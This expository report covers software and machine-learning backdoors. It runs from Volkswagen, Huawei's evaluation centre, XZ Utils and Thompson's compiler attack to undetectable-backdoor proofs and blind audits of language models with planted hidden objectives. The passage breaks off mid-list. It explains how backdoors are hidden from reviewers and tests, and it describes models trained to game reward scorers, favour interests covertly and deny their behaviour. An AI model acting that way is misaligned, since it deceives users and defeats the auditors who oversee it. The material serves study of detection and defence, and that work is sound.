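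Criminal investigators could examine how the code was developed. IAV, a Berlin engineering company half owned by Volkswagen, admitted in its plea agreement with the Department of Justice that a Volkswagen employee had asked it for help with the software in November 2006. On 10 November, an IAV employee acting for Volkswagen wrote the documentation for a change that would turn the existing "acoustic function" into the defeat device. The dates of Bosch's function sheets fit this timeline. A December 2006 version has no test curves, while a May 2007 version for the same unit has five pairs. The two accounts are compatible if Bosch wrote the code to a design from IAV and Volkswagen.

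According to the agreement, IAV and its partners at Volkswagen also called the software "switch logic", "cycle beating" and "emissions-tight mode". Engineers from both companies test-drove cars in the United States to see whether it worked. In 2008 IAV staff gave their manager a detailed summary of the software. He used the summary in a meeting with a Volkswagen manager, who approved the software's use. IAV also admitted knowing that US regulators would have refused the certificates if they had been told about the software.

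According to Volkswagen's agreement, supervisors turned to the software because they had realised that they could not design a diesel engine that both met the new US limits and attracted enough customers. The company admitted that six supervisors and other employees knew that the cars broke the limits and that the software was there to cheat the test, and that they tried to hide both facts from regulators and customers.

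Volkswagen negotiated these admissions with prosecutors, but they are more credible than its earlier denials because they exposed the company to a $2.8 billion criminal fine. However, the agreement uses "supervisors" for senior employees below the Management Board, so this admission does not establish what board members knew. Some of the written record is also gone. The Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests* lists three felonies, including obstruction of justice for destroying documents about the scheme.

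## Huawei equipment and XZ Utils: reviewed source code and the program that ships

Contag and colleagues worked from Volkswagen's finished firmware and some leaked documents, whereas reviewers of Huawei's network equipment and of XZ Utils, a free compression program, could read the source code. A compiler translates source code into a binary, the file of machine instructions that customers receive and their computers run. Reading the source is informative only if the binary came from it. Reviewers of Huawei's products spent years trying to establish that it did. In XZ Utils, an attacker exploited a similar gap between the public source code and the package that people built.

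### The UK's evaluation centre for Huawei

Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, became prominent in Britain in 2004, when it won work on a major upgrade of BT's network. In 2010 the company and the British government agreed on a way to manage the security risks, and that November the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015*, Huawei owned and funded the centre, but the staff's primary obligation was to GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) later took over this role.

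The centre's managing director until 2015 had spent 40 years at GCHQ. Staff had to be UK nationals with the same security clearance as intelligence officers, which made hiring difficult. Between April and December 2015, 359 applications led to nine acceptances, and one person then withdrew. The centre had 25 staff in 2014 and 39 at the end of 2020.

They examined some products in isolation and tested others in laboratory copies of operators' networks. They had access to Huawei's source code, equipment and engineers. Huawei had agreed to deliver requested source code within 30 days and hardware within 12 weeks, but it sometimes missed these deadlines. In 2020 it was late on six of nine hardware requests, though the board judged that this did not affect the centre's work.

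Because Huawei employed the people who examined its products, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee questioned in June 2013 whether they were independent enough, according to the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). In response, the government set up the Oversight Board in early 2014. A GCHQ executive chaired it, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came mainly from government departments and network operators. GCHQ had the final say in any disagreement. Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year and found only minor weaknesses, but its audits did not cover the quality of the technical work.

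### Seven years of reports

The board reported to the National Security Adviser each year, mainly on work done in the previous calendar year.

| Report | Matching source code to binaries | Board's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Centre had begun to develop tools | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2016 | Early work promising | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2017 | Huawei could not build a product repeatably | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
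| 2018 | One product, not yet in use | Limited assurance |
| 2019 | Four pilot products, checks unfinished | Limited assurance |
| 2020 | Eight builds confirmed | Limited assurance |
| 2021 | Eight builds in line with expectations | Specific faults fixed, no overall improvement in quality |

The Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2016* still described matching source to binary as a long-term goal, which the board called "binary equivalence". The centre would compile the source code it had reviewed and show that the result was equivalent to the program running in British networks. The two files could differ as long as reviewers could explain the differences.

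The Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2017* still concluded that the risks were sufficiently mitigated, but two serious problems had already come to light, as the board recounted in its *Annual Report 2018*. Huawei could not build the same product twice and get a consistent binary, and it had extracted only part of the source code from its archives for delivery to the centre. Huawei sent all the packages again, three months ahead of the deadline, and each contained more code than the one it replaced. The reviewers had therefore been reading incomplete source code, and they would have had difficulty noticing this from the code alone. In 2018 the board lowered its assurance to "limited".

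By then, Huawei and the centre had made one product build repeatably, but no operator could use that version because it depended on other software that British networks did not have. In 2019, the HCSEC Oversight Board published the centre's explanation of why repeatable builds were difficult more generally. Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, some of its compilers were out of date and could turn the same source into different binaries, and components with the same version number differed significantly. The centre had described many of these problems in 2016, but Huawei rejected its findings at the time.

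The board also asked Huawei for a plan to repair one product, a 4G mobile base station. According to the board, Huawei's document mainly described the company's processes and their intended results, not what reviewers had seen in the shipped product. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its software development. The board replied that similar commitments since 2012 had brought no discernible improvement.

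The eight matches reported in the Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* gave the NCSC confidence that the centre had inspected those specific products. But Huawei had produced each match as a special project, not as a routine result of its build process, and the NCSC doubted that Huawei could keep doing this. Four British operators were using five different versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and each version needed its own review. Huawei said the versions came from a single global product line, but the NCSC had seen no evidence of this, so the centre could not rely on reviews done in other countries.

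The Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*, published that June, appears to be the last. The board wrote that Huawei had fixed all the vulnerabilities the centre reported in 2020, but the centre kept finding new problems. US trade sanctions had made testing tools harder to obtain, so in November 2020 the centre moved to a separate company, still indirectly owned by Huawei. The government had announced in July 2020 that Huawei would have to leave Britain's 5G networks by 2027. The NCSC had advised operators to stop buying certain products because sanctions would make them harder to assess. The board therefore expected the centre to receive far fewer new products.

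### What the reviewers found

In 2018 the centre compared the use of OpenSSL in two versions of the base station software. OpenSSL is a widely used open-source library for encrypting connections, and developers need to keep it up to date because it often handles data from strangers. The older version contained 70 full copies of four OpenSSL releases, plus 304 partial copies. Huawei had reduced these to six full and 17 partial copies in the newer version, which still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006.

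The reviewers also counted calls to functions that copy data in memory. The standard C function `memcpy` copies as many bytes as the programmer requests without checking whether they fit in the destination, which can cause the same fault as the unchecked login described earlier. Huawei's own rules required programmers to use safer versions, which take the size of the destination and refuse a copy that is too large. On a circuit board that handled traffic from untrusted sources, about 11% of the direct calls to memory-copying functions used unsafe versions.

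Some calls that looked safe in the source code were not. The centre found a definition called `SAFE_LIBRARY_memcpy` that accepted the size of the destination, ignored it and called the ordinary `memcpy`. Its name, like Volkswagen's "acoustic condition", suggested something different from what the code did. Another definition gave the safe function the length of the data in place of the size of the destination, so the check compared a number with itself and always passed. The board thought some developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice".

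In 2019 the centre found critical vulnerabilities in Huawei's fixed-line network equipment that required British operators to take what the board called extraordinary action. Huawei's fix introduced another major fault, and the NCSC required the company to rewrite the code completely. The centre reported many more vulnerabilities that year than in 2018, which the NCSC attributed to better analysis and a few badly written components rather than a decline in quality. The count therefore partly reflected how well the centre was searching.

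### Poor engineering and state interference

In both 2019 and 2020, the NCSC said it did not believe the defects were "a result of Chinese state interference". It blamed poor engineering and warned that a range of attackers could exploit them. The statement covered only the defects the centre had found, so it did not rule out a backdoor the centre had missed, or one in a binary it had not yet matched to its source.

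The pattern of defects supports the NCSC's view. The defects were numerous, basic and spread across the products, and Huawei's internal rules prohibited many of them, whereas a saboteur would need only one. But the same pattern would make a deliberate flaw harder to identify. Deliberately omitting a length check would have created what Thomas and Francillon call a deniable backdoor, hidden among hundreds of similar errors. The NCSC gave no further evidence for its judgement, which may have drawn on intelligence as well as the code.

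Operators could still use the centre's findings without knowing anyone's motive, because they had to fix or contain a serious vulnerability whether or not it was deliberate. The NCSC wrote that it could give even limited assurance only because the centre's work had made the defects in the equipment fairly well understood.

### XZ Utils: a package that differed from the repository

The reviewers in Banbury needed security clearance and Huawei's cooperation, but anyone could read the source code of XZ Utils, which many Linux systems use to compress files. Its developers kept the code in a public repository that recorded every change. However, the people who assemble Linux distributions usually built XZ Utils from a release archive, a package of files that the project's maintainers prepared for each new version.

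For years, a Finnish programmer named Lasse Collin maintained XZ Utils almost alone and without pay. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan submitted a first small improvement, then continued to contribute useful work. In the spring of 2022, other accounts began complaining on the project's mailing list about slow progress and calling for another maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do, and that Jia Tan might take on a larger role. By early 2023, Jia Tan could change the repository directly and was soon publishing releases. Many observers suspect that Jia Tan and the accounts that pressed Collin were part of the same operation, but nobody has publicly established who was behind them.

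On 24 February 2024, Jia Tan released version 5.6.0 with a backdoor in two parts:

- Most of the malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. A compression project needs such files, including damaged ones, to check how the program copes with them.
- The instructions that put this code into the program were only in the release archive, in a modified build script that was missing from the repository.

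Someone who built the program from the repository therefore got a clean copy. Like Volkswagen's software, the script in the archive behaved differently depending on the conditions it detected. It inserted the backdoor only when the build appeared to be producing a package for certain common Linux distributions on ordinary PC processors.

The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to computers remotely. OpenSSH does not use XZ Utils itself, but some distributions had modified it in a way that indirectly loaded the XZ library. The library could then intercept part of the login process and run commands from anyone who held a particular secret key. Without the key, outsiders couldn't trigger the backdoor by sending guesses. Researchers later demonstrated the backdoor by substituting their own key, as others had done with the constants of Dual EC.

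Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was measuring small performance differences on a test version of Debian, a major Linux distribution. He noticed that failed login attempts were using a surprising amount of processor time. In one comparison, they took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the extra time to the XZ library and remembered odd error messages that a memory-checking tool had produced a few weeks earlier. He published his findings on a security mailing list on 29 March. The backdoor had reached test and fast-moving versions of several distributions, but not the stable versions that most servers use.

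### Why open review missed it

Reviewers usually read changes in the repository, and the decisive script was not there. Release archives of this kind routinely contain long, automatically generated build scripts that are not in the repository, so one more difference did not stand out. Reviewers also couldn't read the test files as text, and they had no obvious way to tell hidden code from the random bytes expected in damaged compressed data.

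Thousands of people depended on XZ Utils, but hardly anyone besides Collin reviewed Jia Tan's work, and Jia Tan had commit rights. Distributors noticed the memory errors in version 5.6.0, but Jia Tan gave an innocent explanation and released version 5.6.1, which was supposed to fix them. Richard Jones, a Red Hat developer, later said he had worked with Jia Tan on the problem without suspecting anything.

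Even a visible change could escape notice. In February 2024, Jia Tan added a test to the repository that checked whether the computer supported a security feature called Landlock. The test contained a stray full stop that prevented it from compiling, so the build always concluded that the feature was unavailable. The full stop looked like a typing error. It was probably deliberate, given the backdoor, but the full stop alone is not proof of intent.

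Openness did help once Freund had a reason to look. He could compare the archive with the repository and read the build script, and other people could confirm and extend his analysis within days. With a closed product, he might have been able to report only that logins were slow.

### Thompson's compiler

A careful comparison of the archive with the repository would have exposed the extra script. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described an attack that leaves nothing to find in any source file. He traced the idea to an earlier US Air Force study of the security of the Multics operating system.

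The attack depends on the fact that programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates. Each new version then has to go through an existing compiler. An attacker can use this as follows:

1. Add code to the compiler's source that recognises the source of the login program. Whenever the compiler translates that program, it also inserts a master password.
2. Add more code that recognises the source of the compiler itself. Whenever the compiler translates its own source, it inserts both additions into the new compiler.
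3. Compile this source and install the resulting binary as the official compiler.
4. Delete both additions from the source.

The source code of the compiler and the login program is now clean. But if a user rebuilds the compiler from that source, the installed compiler detects that it is compiling its own source and puts both additions back. The new compiler then inserts the backdoor when it compiles the login program. The backdoor passes from one binary to the next, although a complete review of the source would find nothing.

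Thompson built such a compiler, and in 2023 the programmer Russ Cox published its code with Thompson's permission. Criminals have used simpler attacks of the same kind. A virus called Induc, discovered in 2009, infected a standard library of the Delphi programming language, so programs compiled on an infected computer carried the virus. In 2015 Chinese developers who had downloaded a tampered copy of Apple's programming tools unknowingly released infected iPhone apps.

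The code that Thompson's attack adds to a compiler has to keep recognising the compiler as its developers change it, and it must not cause noticeable errors. These requirements make the attack harder to sustain, but a user can't tell from them whether a particular compiler is clean.

### Diverse double-compiling

David A. Wheeler developed a test for this, which he presented in 2005 and set out more fully in his 2009 doctoral dissertation at George Mason University. Diverse double-compiling uses a second compiler to check the first. Let A be the compiler under suspicion, S its published source code and T a different compiler for the same language, preferably from an unrelated developer. In the simplest case, where A was compiled from S by an earlier copy of itself, the procedure is:

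1. Compile S with A. The result should be identical to A. If it isn't, the build may not be repeatable or S may be the wrong version, and the tester has to resolve this first.
2. Compile S with T and call the result X. Its machine instructions will differ from those of A because T translates differently, but X should behave as S specifies.
3. Compile S with X and call the result Y.
4. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

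If A is a faithful translation of S, then A and X are two versions of the same program. They contain different instructions but do the same job, so they should produce the same output when they compile S. A produces A, as step 1 showed, and X produces Y, so Y should be identical to A.

Suppose A contains Thompson's additions and T does not. Step 1 still succeeds, because A reproduces itself along with its additions. But T translates only what is written in S, so X is clean and produces a clean Y, and the comparison in step 4 fails.

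The conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- T does not contain hidden code that changes how it compiles S. It may contain other backdoors.
- T translates S correctly, which also means that S must not rely on features that only A supports.
- The compilers are deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output.
- The computer, its operating system and the comparison tool do not interfere.

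Wheeler proved formally that, under his assumptions, a match shows that A corresponds to S. He also applied the method to real compilers, including the GNU C compiler, using an Intel compiler as T. A mismatch is weaker evidence. His first comparison of tcc, a small compiler, failed because of accidental defects, including stray bytes in how it stored certain numbers.

An attacker could defeat the test by corrupting T as well, but would have to know which compiler the tester would choose. The tester can pick an old or obscure one, or write a simple one, since T may be slow and is needed only once. In 2023, developers of the Guix distribution instead built their compilers up in stages from a 357-byte program, small enough for a person to check by hand. Their procedure still relied on an existing operating system and some ready-made tools.

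### Reproducible builds

Diverse double-compiling checks a compiler. Independent people can check other programs in a similar way, by compiling the published source and comparing their results with the developer's binary. This works best with a reproducible build, in which compiling the same source produces a bit-for-bit identical program.

They can each run their copy of the program through a hash function and compare the short results, without sending each other all of it. In the example below, the "program" is a five-letter file, and the hash function is SHA-256, which gives 64 characters. The table lists the first 16.

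| Who built it | Contents of the file | Start of the hash |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | hello | 2cf24dba5fb0a30e |
| Independent rebuilder | hello | 2cf24dba5fb0a30e |
| Rebuilder, if the source gives a different file | Hello | 185f8db32271fe25 |

The first two hashes match. If the rebuilder had obtained the third, the mismatch would show that the files differed, but not that the difference was a single capital letter or which file was wrong.

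Most programs don't produce identical binaries each time they are built unless developers work to make them do so. Many build tools write the current time into the binary, so two untampered builds made a minute apart have completely different hashes. The order in which the computer lists files, the folder name and the language settings can also change the result. Developers have to remove these differences, for example by having every build use the date of the last source change instead of the current time. They also have to record the versions of the compiler and other tools they used. Huawei's build process, with its cluttered machines and unpredictable compilers, had almost none of these controls.

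Debian has worked on the problem since 2013. When it released version 9 in June 2017, it announced that more than 90% of its source packages would build identically, and its tests have since put the share at around 95%. The remaining 5% amounts to well over a thousand packages. For most of that time, the tests compared two builds made in Debian's own laboratory, which shows that a package can be reproduced but not that the copy on the download servers came from its source. Since late 2024, Debian has also published results from rebuilding the packages it distributes. Version 13, released in August 2025, offers a tool that lists which installed packages rebuilders have reproduced.

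A match means that the compiled program corresponds to a particular source and set of build tools. If every rebuilder uses the same corrupted compiler, they will all get the same corrupted program. The source can also be harmful. Debian's packagers built XZ Utils from Jia Tan's release archive, and anyone who repeated their build from that archive would have obtained a bit-for-bit identical library, including the backdoor. A rebuilder would have had to start from the public repository to detect the difference. Jia Tan could have prevented that by putting the script in the repository too, but someone would then have been more likely to read it.

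For AI models, the corresponding link is between the published training data and code and the finished model. Proofs about how a model was trained are meant to establish this link, but, as with ordinary software, it does not show whether that data and code are of good quality. In 2019 the Oversight Board wrote that linking source to binary "in no way confers an assurance on either engineering quality or security". A year later, it reported both the first eight matches between source and binary for Huawei's products and the critical vulnerabilities in the company's fixed-line equipment.

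## Backdoors in machine-learning models that no efficient test can find

A reviewer who reads source code, as Huawei's reviewers in Banbury did, can ask what each line is for, because a programmer wrote it for some purpose. A trained machine-learning model, by contrast, consists of a fairly short program that multiplies and adds, and a large set of numbers, called weights, that the program multiplies by. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them until the outputs fit the training data, so nobody can say why a particular weight is 0.317 rather than 0.318.

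If a loan model has only three weights and computes 2 × income − 3 × debt + years in work, anyone can see how each input affects the score. But if it computes a thousand such sums, passes each one through a curve and adds up the results, a reader can reproduce every output without knowing which inputs would give a strange one. Published weights, like the S-boxes of DES, specify exactly what the system computes without explaining why.

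Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a model can pass accuracy tests and still contain a backdoor. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on applications it has kept back. But the company has a secret key that it can use to get any application approved by altering it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, and it could sell these approvals to applicants.

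### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two ways of producing a model: an honest training procedure, and a tampered one that also produces a key. A tester receives a model from one of them and either flags it as suspicious or passes it. A tester who flags everything catches every backdoor but also accuses every honest developer, so what counts is the difference between the two rates:

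| P(tester flags an honest model) − P(tester flags a backdoored model) |

The backdoor is undetectable if this difference is negligible for every efficient tester. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the level of security, such as the length of the key. Trying all 2ⁿ keys is not efficient. The difference is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on for every power of n.

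The strength of an undetectability claim depends on what the tester can access. Black-box undetectability assumes a tester who can only send inputs and read outputs, while white-box undetectability assumes one who has the complete description of the model. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) specifies that this description includes every weight and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker version for testers who see only statistics such as the average error, which is roughly what someone reading published benchmark scores sees.

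Their paper has three main constructions:

| Models covered | Tester's access | Unproven assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier, from any training procedure | Black-box | One-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features | White-box | Certain problems about high-dimensional grids, called lattices, are hard even for quantum computers |
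| Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs | White-box | It is hard to find a small group of fully connected points hidden in a large random network |

Most cryptographers believe these assumptions, and much of modern cryptography would fail without the one in the first row.

### A backdoor that needs a signature

The black-box construction uses digital signatures. The signer has a secret key for signing messages and publishes a second key that anyone can use to check the signatures. Someone who has the public key, and even many signed messages, cannot sign a new message without the secret key.

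The company adds a signature check to an ordinary model. The check treats part of every input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever output the message specifies. Otherwise, it gives its ordinary output.

A tester without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature, so every query gets the same answer as it would from the original model. The two models are equally accurate on any test set the bank can assemble. The backdoor is better concealed than the secret string in the D-Link router, which an analyst could use after finding it. Someone who finds the signature check and copies the public key still cannot open the backdoor. Watching the company's customers doesn't help either, because their signatures are valid only for their own messages. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

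The input needs room for a signature. A photograph with a million pixels has plenty, while a form with ten short fields may not.

Goldwasser and colleagues say that someone who reads the weights may be able to tell that the model has a backdoor, since the theorem does not guarantee that the check is hidden from such an inspection. They also designed a version of the check that fits into four network layers and looks more like the result of ordinary training, but they could not prove that it is undetectable.

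### Tampering only with the random numbers

The white-box constructions work differently. Random Fourier features, a method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007, produces a model of the form

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

Here x is the list of features in an application, and gᵢ·x is the sum of those features, each multiplied by a random weight. The program draws the numbers in gᵢ and bᵢ once and never changes them. Training sets only the wᵢ, which determine how much each cosine counts. A positive total means approval and a negative one means rejection.

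The dishonest company runs the same procedure on the agreed data, but draws the gᵢ from a slightly different source. It uses a secret list of numbers s, and for every i, gᵢ·s is almost exactly a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an application therefore shifts the angle in every cosine by almost exactly a whole number of turns plus half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign.

Suppose that gᵢ·x + bᵢ is 0.1 for one of the cosines, and gᵢ·s is 2.5. Before the change, the cosine is cos(2π × 0.1) = 0.81. Afterwards, it is cos(2π × 2.6) = −0.81. The same happens to all the others, so the total changes sign and a rejection becomes an approval. (The proof also assumes that no total is extremely close to zero to begin with.)

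Someone who knows s can quickly confirm the relation, but to everyone else the gᵢ look like ordinary random draws. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any efficient method of distinguishing the gᵢ from such draws would also solve the lattice problems in the table, which are the basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The construction for ReLU units hides a direction in which the random weights vary slightly more than they should. This backdoor can push decisions only one way, and the paper only sketches the proof for it.

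These backdoors are easy to copy. Anyone who obtains the original and altered versions of one application can subtract one from the other to get s, then use s to alter any other application. The two versions would also let the bank prove that the backdoor exists.

### What an honest-looking account leaves open

Suppose the company accurately publishes its training data, its code, the finished weights and even the random numbers it used. An auditor who runs the code on the data with those random numbers will get the same model, just as anyone who rebuilt XZ Utils from the release archive got the same library. The proof shows that the backdoor remains undetectable even after the company reveals its random numbers. As with the point Q in Dual EC, the numbers look random, and the danger comes from a relation that only their author knows.

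The auditor therefore also needs evidence of where the random numbers came from. Goldwasser and colleagues describe three ways to get it:

- The client supplies the random numbers.
- The company proves that it drew them correctly.
- Several servers generate them together, using a protocol that works unless all of them are dishonest.

The client must then check that the company trained the model with those numbers. This requires a proof of training, which takes considerably more work to produce than the training itself. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that this approach suits a client who has already settled on a procedure and only needs computing power. If the client also relies on the company's expertise, the company chooses the data and the method, and correct random numbers don't rule out a backdoor in those. Developers of commercial language models make all these choices themselves.

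### How far the theorems reach

The white-box theorems of 2022 cover networks with a single hidden layer whose random weights stay fixed. Most modern networks have many layers, and training changes all of them. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) also notes that the proof compares tampered weights with draws from a known distribution, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of an already trained model's weights. Without one, it is unclear to both the person hiding a backdoor and the tester what an honest model should look like.

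The theorems also describe what happens as n grows, so they provide little information about a model of a particular size. In the cosine construction, the company can limit the change to the square root of the number of features, the fourth root, or any other fixed root. With 10,000 features, the fourth root is ten, but the proof then relies on lattice problems in about ten dimensions, which an ordinary computer can solve. A change small enough to escape notice may therefore leave the backdoor without any proven protection.

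Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report a more serious limitation in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. People without the key can efficiently find alterations at least as effective as the ones the cosine backdoor provides, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The company's tampering is still undetectable, but the key gives it no power that a capable outsider lacks. The bank would have a security problem because many people could manipulate its model.

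Further training can also fail to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show this for the signature construction, and show that anyone can make a network immune to gradient descent, the usual training method. They run three copies of the network in parallel and take the majority output. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in it would affect the output. Changing one weight affects only one copy, so the majority output stays the same and the weights are never adjusted. A client would probably notice that training had no effect, and an inspector would see the three copies. The paper leaves open whether the white-box backdoors can survive further training.

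Two later lines of work extend the white-box result to larger models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses obfuscation, a cryptographic way of scrambling a program so that it still runs but hides its inner workings. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, this covers a class of neural networks and language models, but the method is far too inefficient for practical use. The honest models with which the backdoored ones are compared must also contain scrambled programs. An auditor who knows that ordinary training does not produce such programs could refuse any model that has one.

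Bogdanov and colleagues' own construction covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed set of random weights that turns n input numbers into a smaller number m.
- In the remaining layers, small changes in the input cannot cause very large changes in the output, or the reverse.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, as in digital images.

The backdoor makes a particular change to the input have almost no effect on the model. For example, if a sum in the first layer has the weights 0.9, −0.4, 0.7 and −0.2, adding 1 to each of the first two inputs and subtracting 1 from each of the last two changes the sum by 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.7 + 0.2 = 0, so everything after that sum receives the same value as before. With four weights, anyone can find such a pattern by trying all 16 combinations of plus and minus. With thousands of weights and many sums to balance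 at once, no efficient method can find a pattern that comes close to balancing them, under standard assumptions about lattices. But the trainer can choose the pattern first and then draw weights to fit it.

Even a tester with unlimited computing power can barely distinguish these weights from honest ones. The rates at which the tester flags honest and backdoored models differ by at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, that is 0.1, so a tester who sees equal numbers of honest and backdoored models would be right at most about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. This result is stronger than the 2022 one because it does not depend on the tester's computing power, but weaker because 0.1 is not negligible. The bound shrinks slowly as n/m grows, whereas the trainer's advantage over outsiders grows roughly as 2^(n/m).

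Honest models of this kind almost certainly contain such patterns too, but nobody knows them. Even if a tester found one, that would not show that the trainer planted it. A trainer who did plant a pattern can prove they know it by revealing it, and Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using this to establish who trained a model.

Two other constructions from 2026 apply to practical image classifiers, including ones that someone else has already trained. The case that these backdoors are undetectable relies on computational assumptions or on experiments with existing defences, so a better test might still expose them. None of the proofs covers an ordinary large language model as developers now train it. The proofs show that inspecting the weights cannot guarantee in general that a model has no backdoor, but they do not show that any particular released model has one.

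### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user may be able to disable a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. Goldwasser and colleagues propose smoothing, in which the user runs the model on several copies of each input, with random noise added to each copy, and averages the outputs. If a backdoor depends on a small, precise change to the input, the noise masks that change.

For a model whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, they prove that two inputs a distance D apart get smoothed outputs that differ by at most

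3.84 × D / σ

where σ is the typical size of the noise added to each feature. Suppose that the inputs are images with pixel values from 0 to 255, and that the backdoor changes 25 pixels by one step each. The distance D is then √25 = 5. To keep the outputs within 0.5 of each other, σ has to be about 38, which makes the image noticeably grainy. If the backdoor needs a distance of 50, σ has to be about 384, more than the whole range of pixel values, and little of the image would survive.

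The bound holds for any model, even if its trainer was malicious. Smoothing can make a model less accurate, but the user can measure the loss of accuracy on test data. The main weakness is that a trainer who knows σ can design a backdoor that uses larger changes.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes another weakness. In its example, a tax authority buys a model that selects returns for closer examination, and the developer has a secret list of people whose returns should always pass. This hidden criterion needs no altered input. The developer can make the model give the wrong answer for a listed person's return and for everything close to it, so averaging over nearby inputs gives the same wrong answer.

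Their alternative is to question the model far away from the suspicious input. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. The idea comes from work on correcting faulty programs in the 1980s and 1990s. Suppose that a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and that someone has planted a wrong answer for 37 + 45. The user picks a random number, say 20, and asks for three other results:

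1. 37 + 20 = 57
2. 45 − 20 = 25
3. 57 + 25 = 82

The user gets the right answer without asking the planted question. If the program is wrong on a random 15% of questions, all three results are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

The same approach works for some machine-learning models. Suppose the correct output is a linear function of the input, so it changes at a constant rate along any straight line. The user picks two random points on a line through the suspicious input. If the points lie 2 and 3 units from that input in the same direction and the model outputs 14 and 16, the output rises by 2 per unit, so the value at the suspicious input should be 14 − 2 × 2 = 10. The user repeats this on other lines and takes the median. The developer could corrupt the result only by making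 the model wrong on a large share of all inputs, which an ordinary accuracy test would reveal.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove versions of this for linear functions, polynomials and a class that includes shallow decision trees. The proofs require the model only to have good average accuracy, which the user can check. They also assume that the correct answers exactly or closely follow a function of one of these types, and that the inputs are spread evenly over a known range.

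The procedure for linear functions needs no new labelled data, but it magnifies small errors. With 1,000 features, the basic version guarantees a result accurate to within 1 only if the model is accurate to within 1/20,000 on most inputs. A refined version magnifies errors less when the errors in the real data are random rather than malicious.

The cleaned outputs are essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor, so they also provide no evidence about what the developer did. The method cannot work for every task. If the correct answers follow no pattern, knowing some of them does not help predict the rest, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that cleaning a model then takes about as much data as training a new one. They consider their results preliminary evidence that such methods could eventually protect real models.

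## Finding behaviour deliberately planted in language models

Nobody has proved that auditors can or cannot find a backdoor in an ordinary large language model, so researchers test this by experiment. They plant a behaviour in a model, let auditors search for it, and count how often the auditors succeed. The researchers can check the results because they know what they planted, whereas nobody has a complete list of the hidden behaviours in a released model such as Grok or Qwen.

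### A blind audit with four teams

In a blind audit, one team trains a model with a concealed behaviour, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported the best-known example in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Their model's concealed objective was to give automated scorers whatever it had learned they reward, even where users would not want it. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong.

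Four teams investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send messages and read the replies, did not find it. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, provoking the model into unusual replies, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into components that people can label by topic.

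The training data was probably the biggest advantage. An auditor who has only the model must find a situation in which the behaviour appears, but an auditor with the data can search it for passages that describe or demonstrate the behaviour. The experiment alone can't establish that the data mattered most, because the fourth team lacked the weights as well as the data, and it was only one team working on one model. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that black-box audits missed a narrow planted loyalty unless the auditors knew whom it favoured, and usually missed it even then. Checks of the training data, however, identified poisoned examples.

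Outside auditors seldom have that option. Developers usually keep their training data private, even when they let anyone download the weights.

### AuditBench: 56 models and an automated auditor

A team that has learned the answer can't repeat a blind audit. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent and gave it 56 models to investigate, all based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in many ordinary replies, while others need a trigger. For example, some models give only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic, and some subtly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy.

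Four models share each behaviour. Two learned it from documents describing it and two from conversations demonstrating it. In each pair, one model then received stronger training against admitting the behaviour than the other.

The agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Each run has four steps:

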